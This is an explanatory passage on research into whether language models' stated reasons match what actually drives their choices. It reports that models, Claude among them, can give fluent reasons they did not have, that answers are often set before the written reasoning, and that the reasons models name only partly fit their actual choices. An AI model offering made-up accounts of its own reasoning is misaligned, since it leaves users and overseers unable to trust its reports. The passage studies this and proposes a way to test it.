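A fluent reason for an answer is no evidence that the model had that reason, or even made the choice, before the answer appeared. A model can write the same sentence whether it had a reason or is making one up, just as Johansson's participants sounded equally confident about real and swapped choices. When Claude said it had meant to write "bread" and explained why, its explanation likewise didn't show where the word came from.

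Models' choices still have causes, and some choices begin before the written answer. Cox and colleagues could often predict a model's answer from its activations before it began to reason. When they replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of the answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. In most cases, then, the model did not need its written reasons to reach its answer, but they could still influence it. When the researchers inserted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task about spotting anachronisms.

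Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that language models can choose systematically even when the reasons they give are unreliable. They had models choose between pairs of options that differed in several graded qualities, then fitted a statistical model to the choices. The statistical model predicted new choices well, but the quality that a language model named as most important only partly matched the one that best explained its choice.

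Their approach suggests a way to test a reason without relying on how convincing it sounds. In Shkolnikov's game, option 8 had the value 84. If a model openly chooses that option and its stated reason is that 8 is even, researchers can move 84 to an odd-numbered option and repeat the choice in many new conversations. If the model picks 84 just as often, the even number did not cause the original choice.
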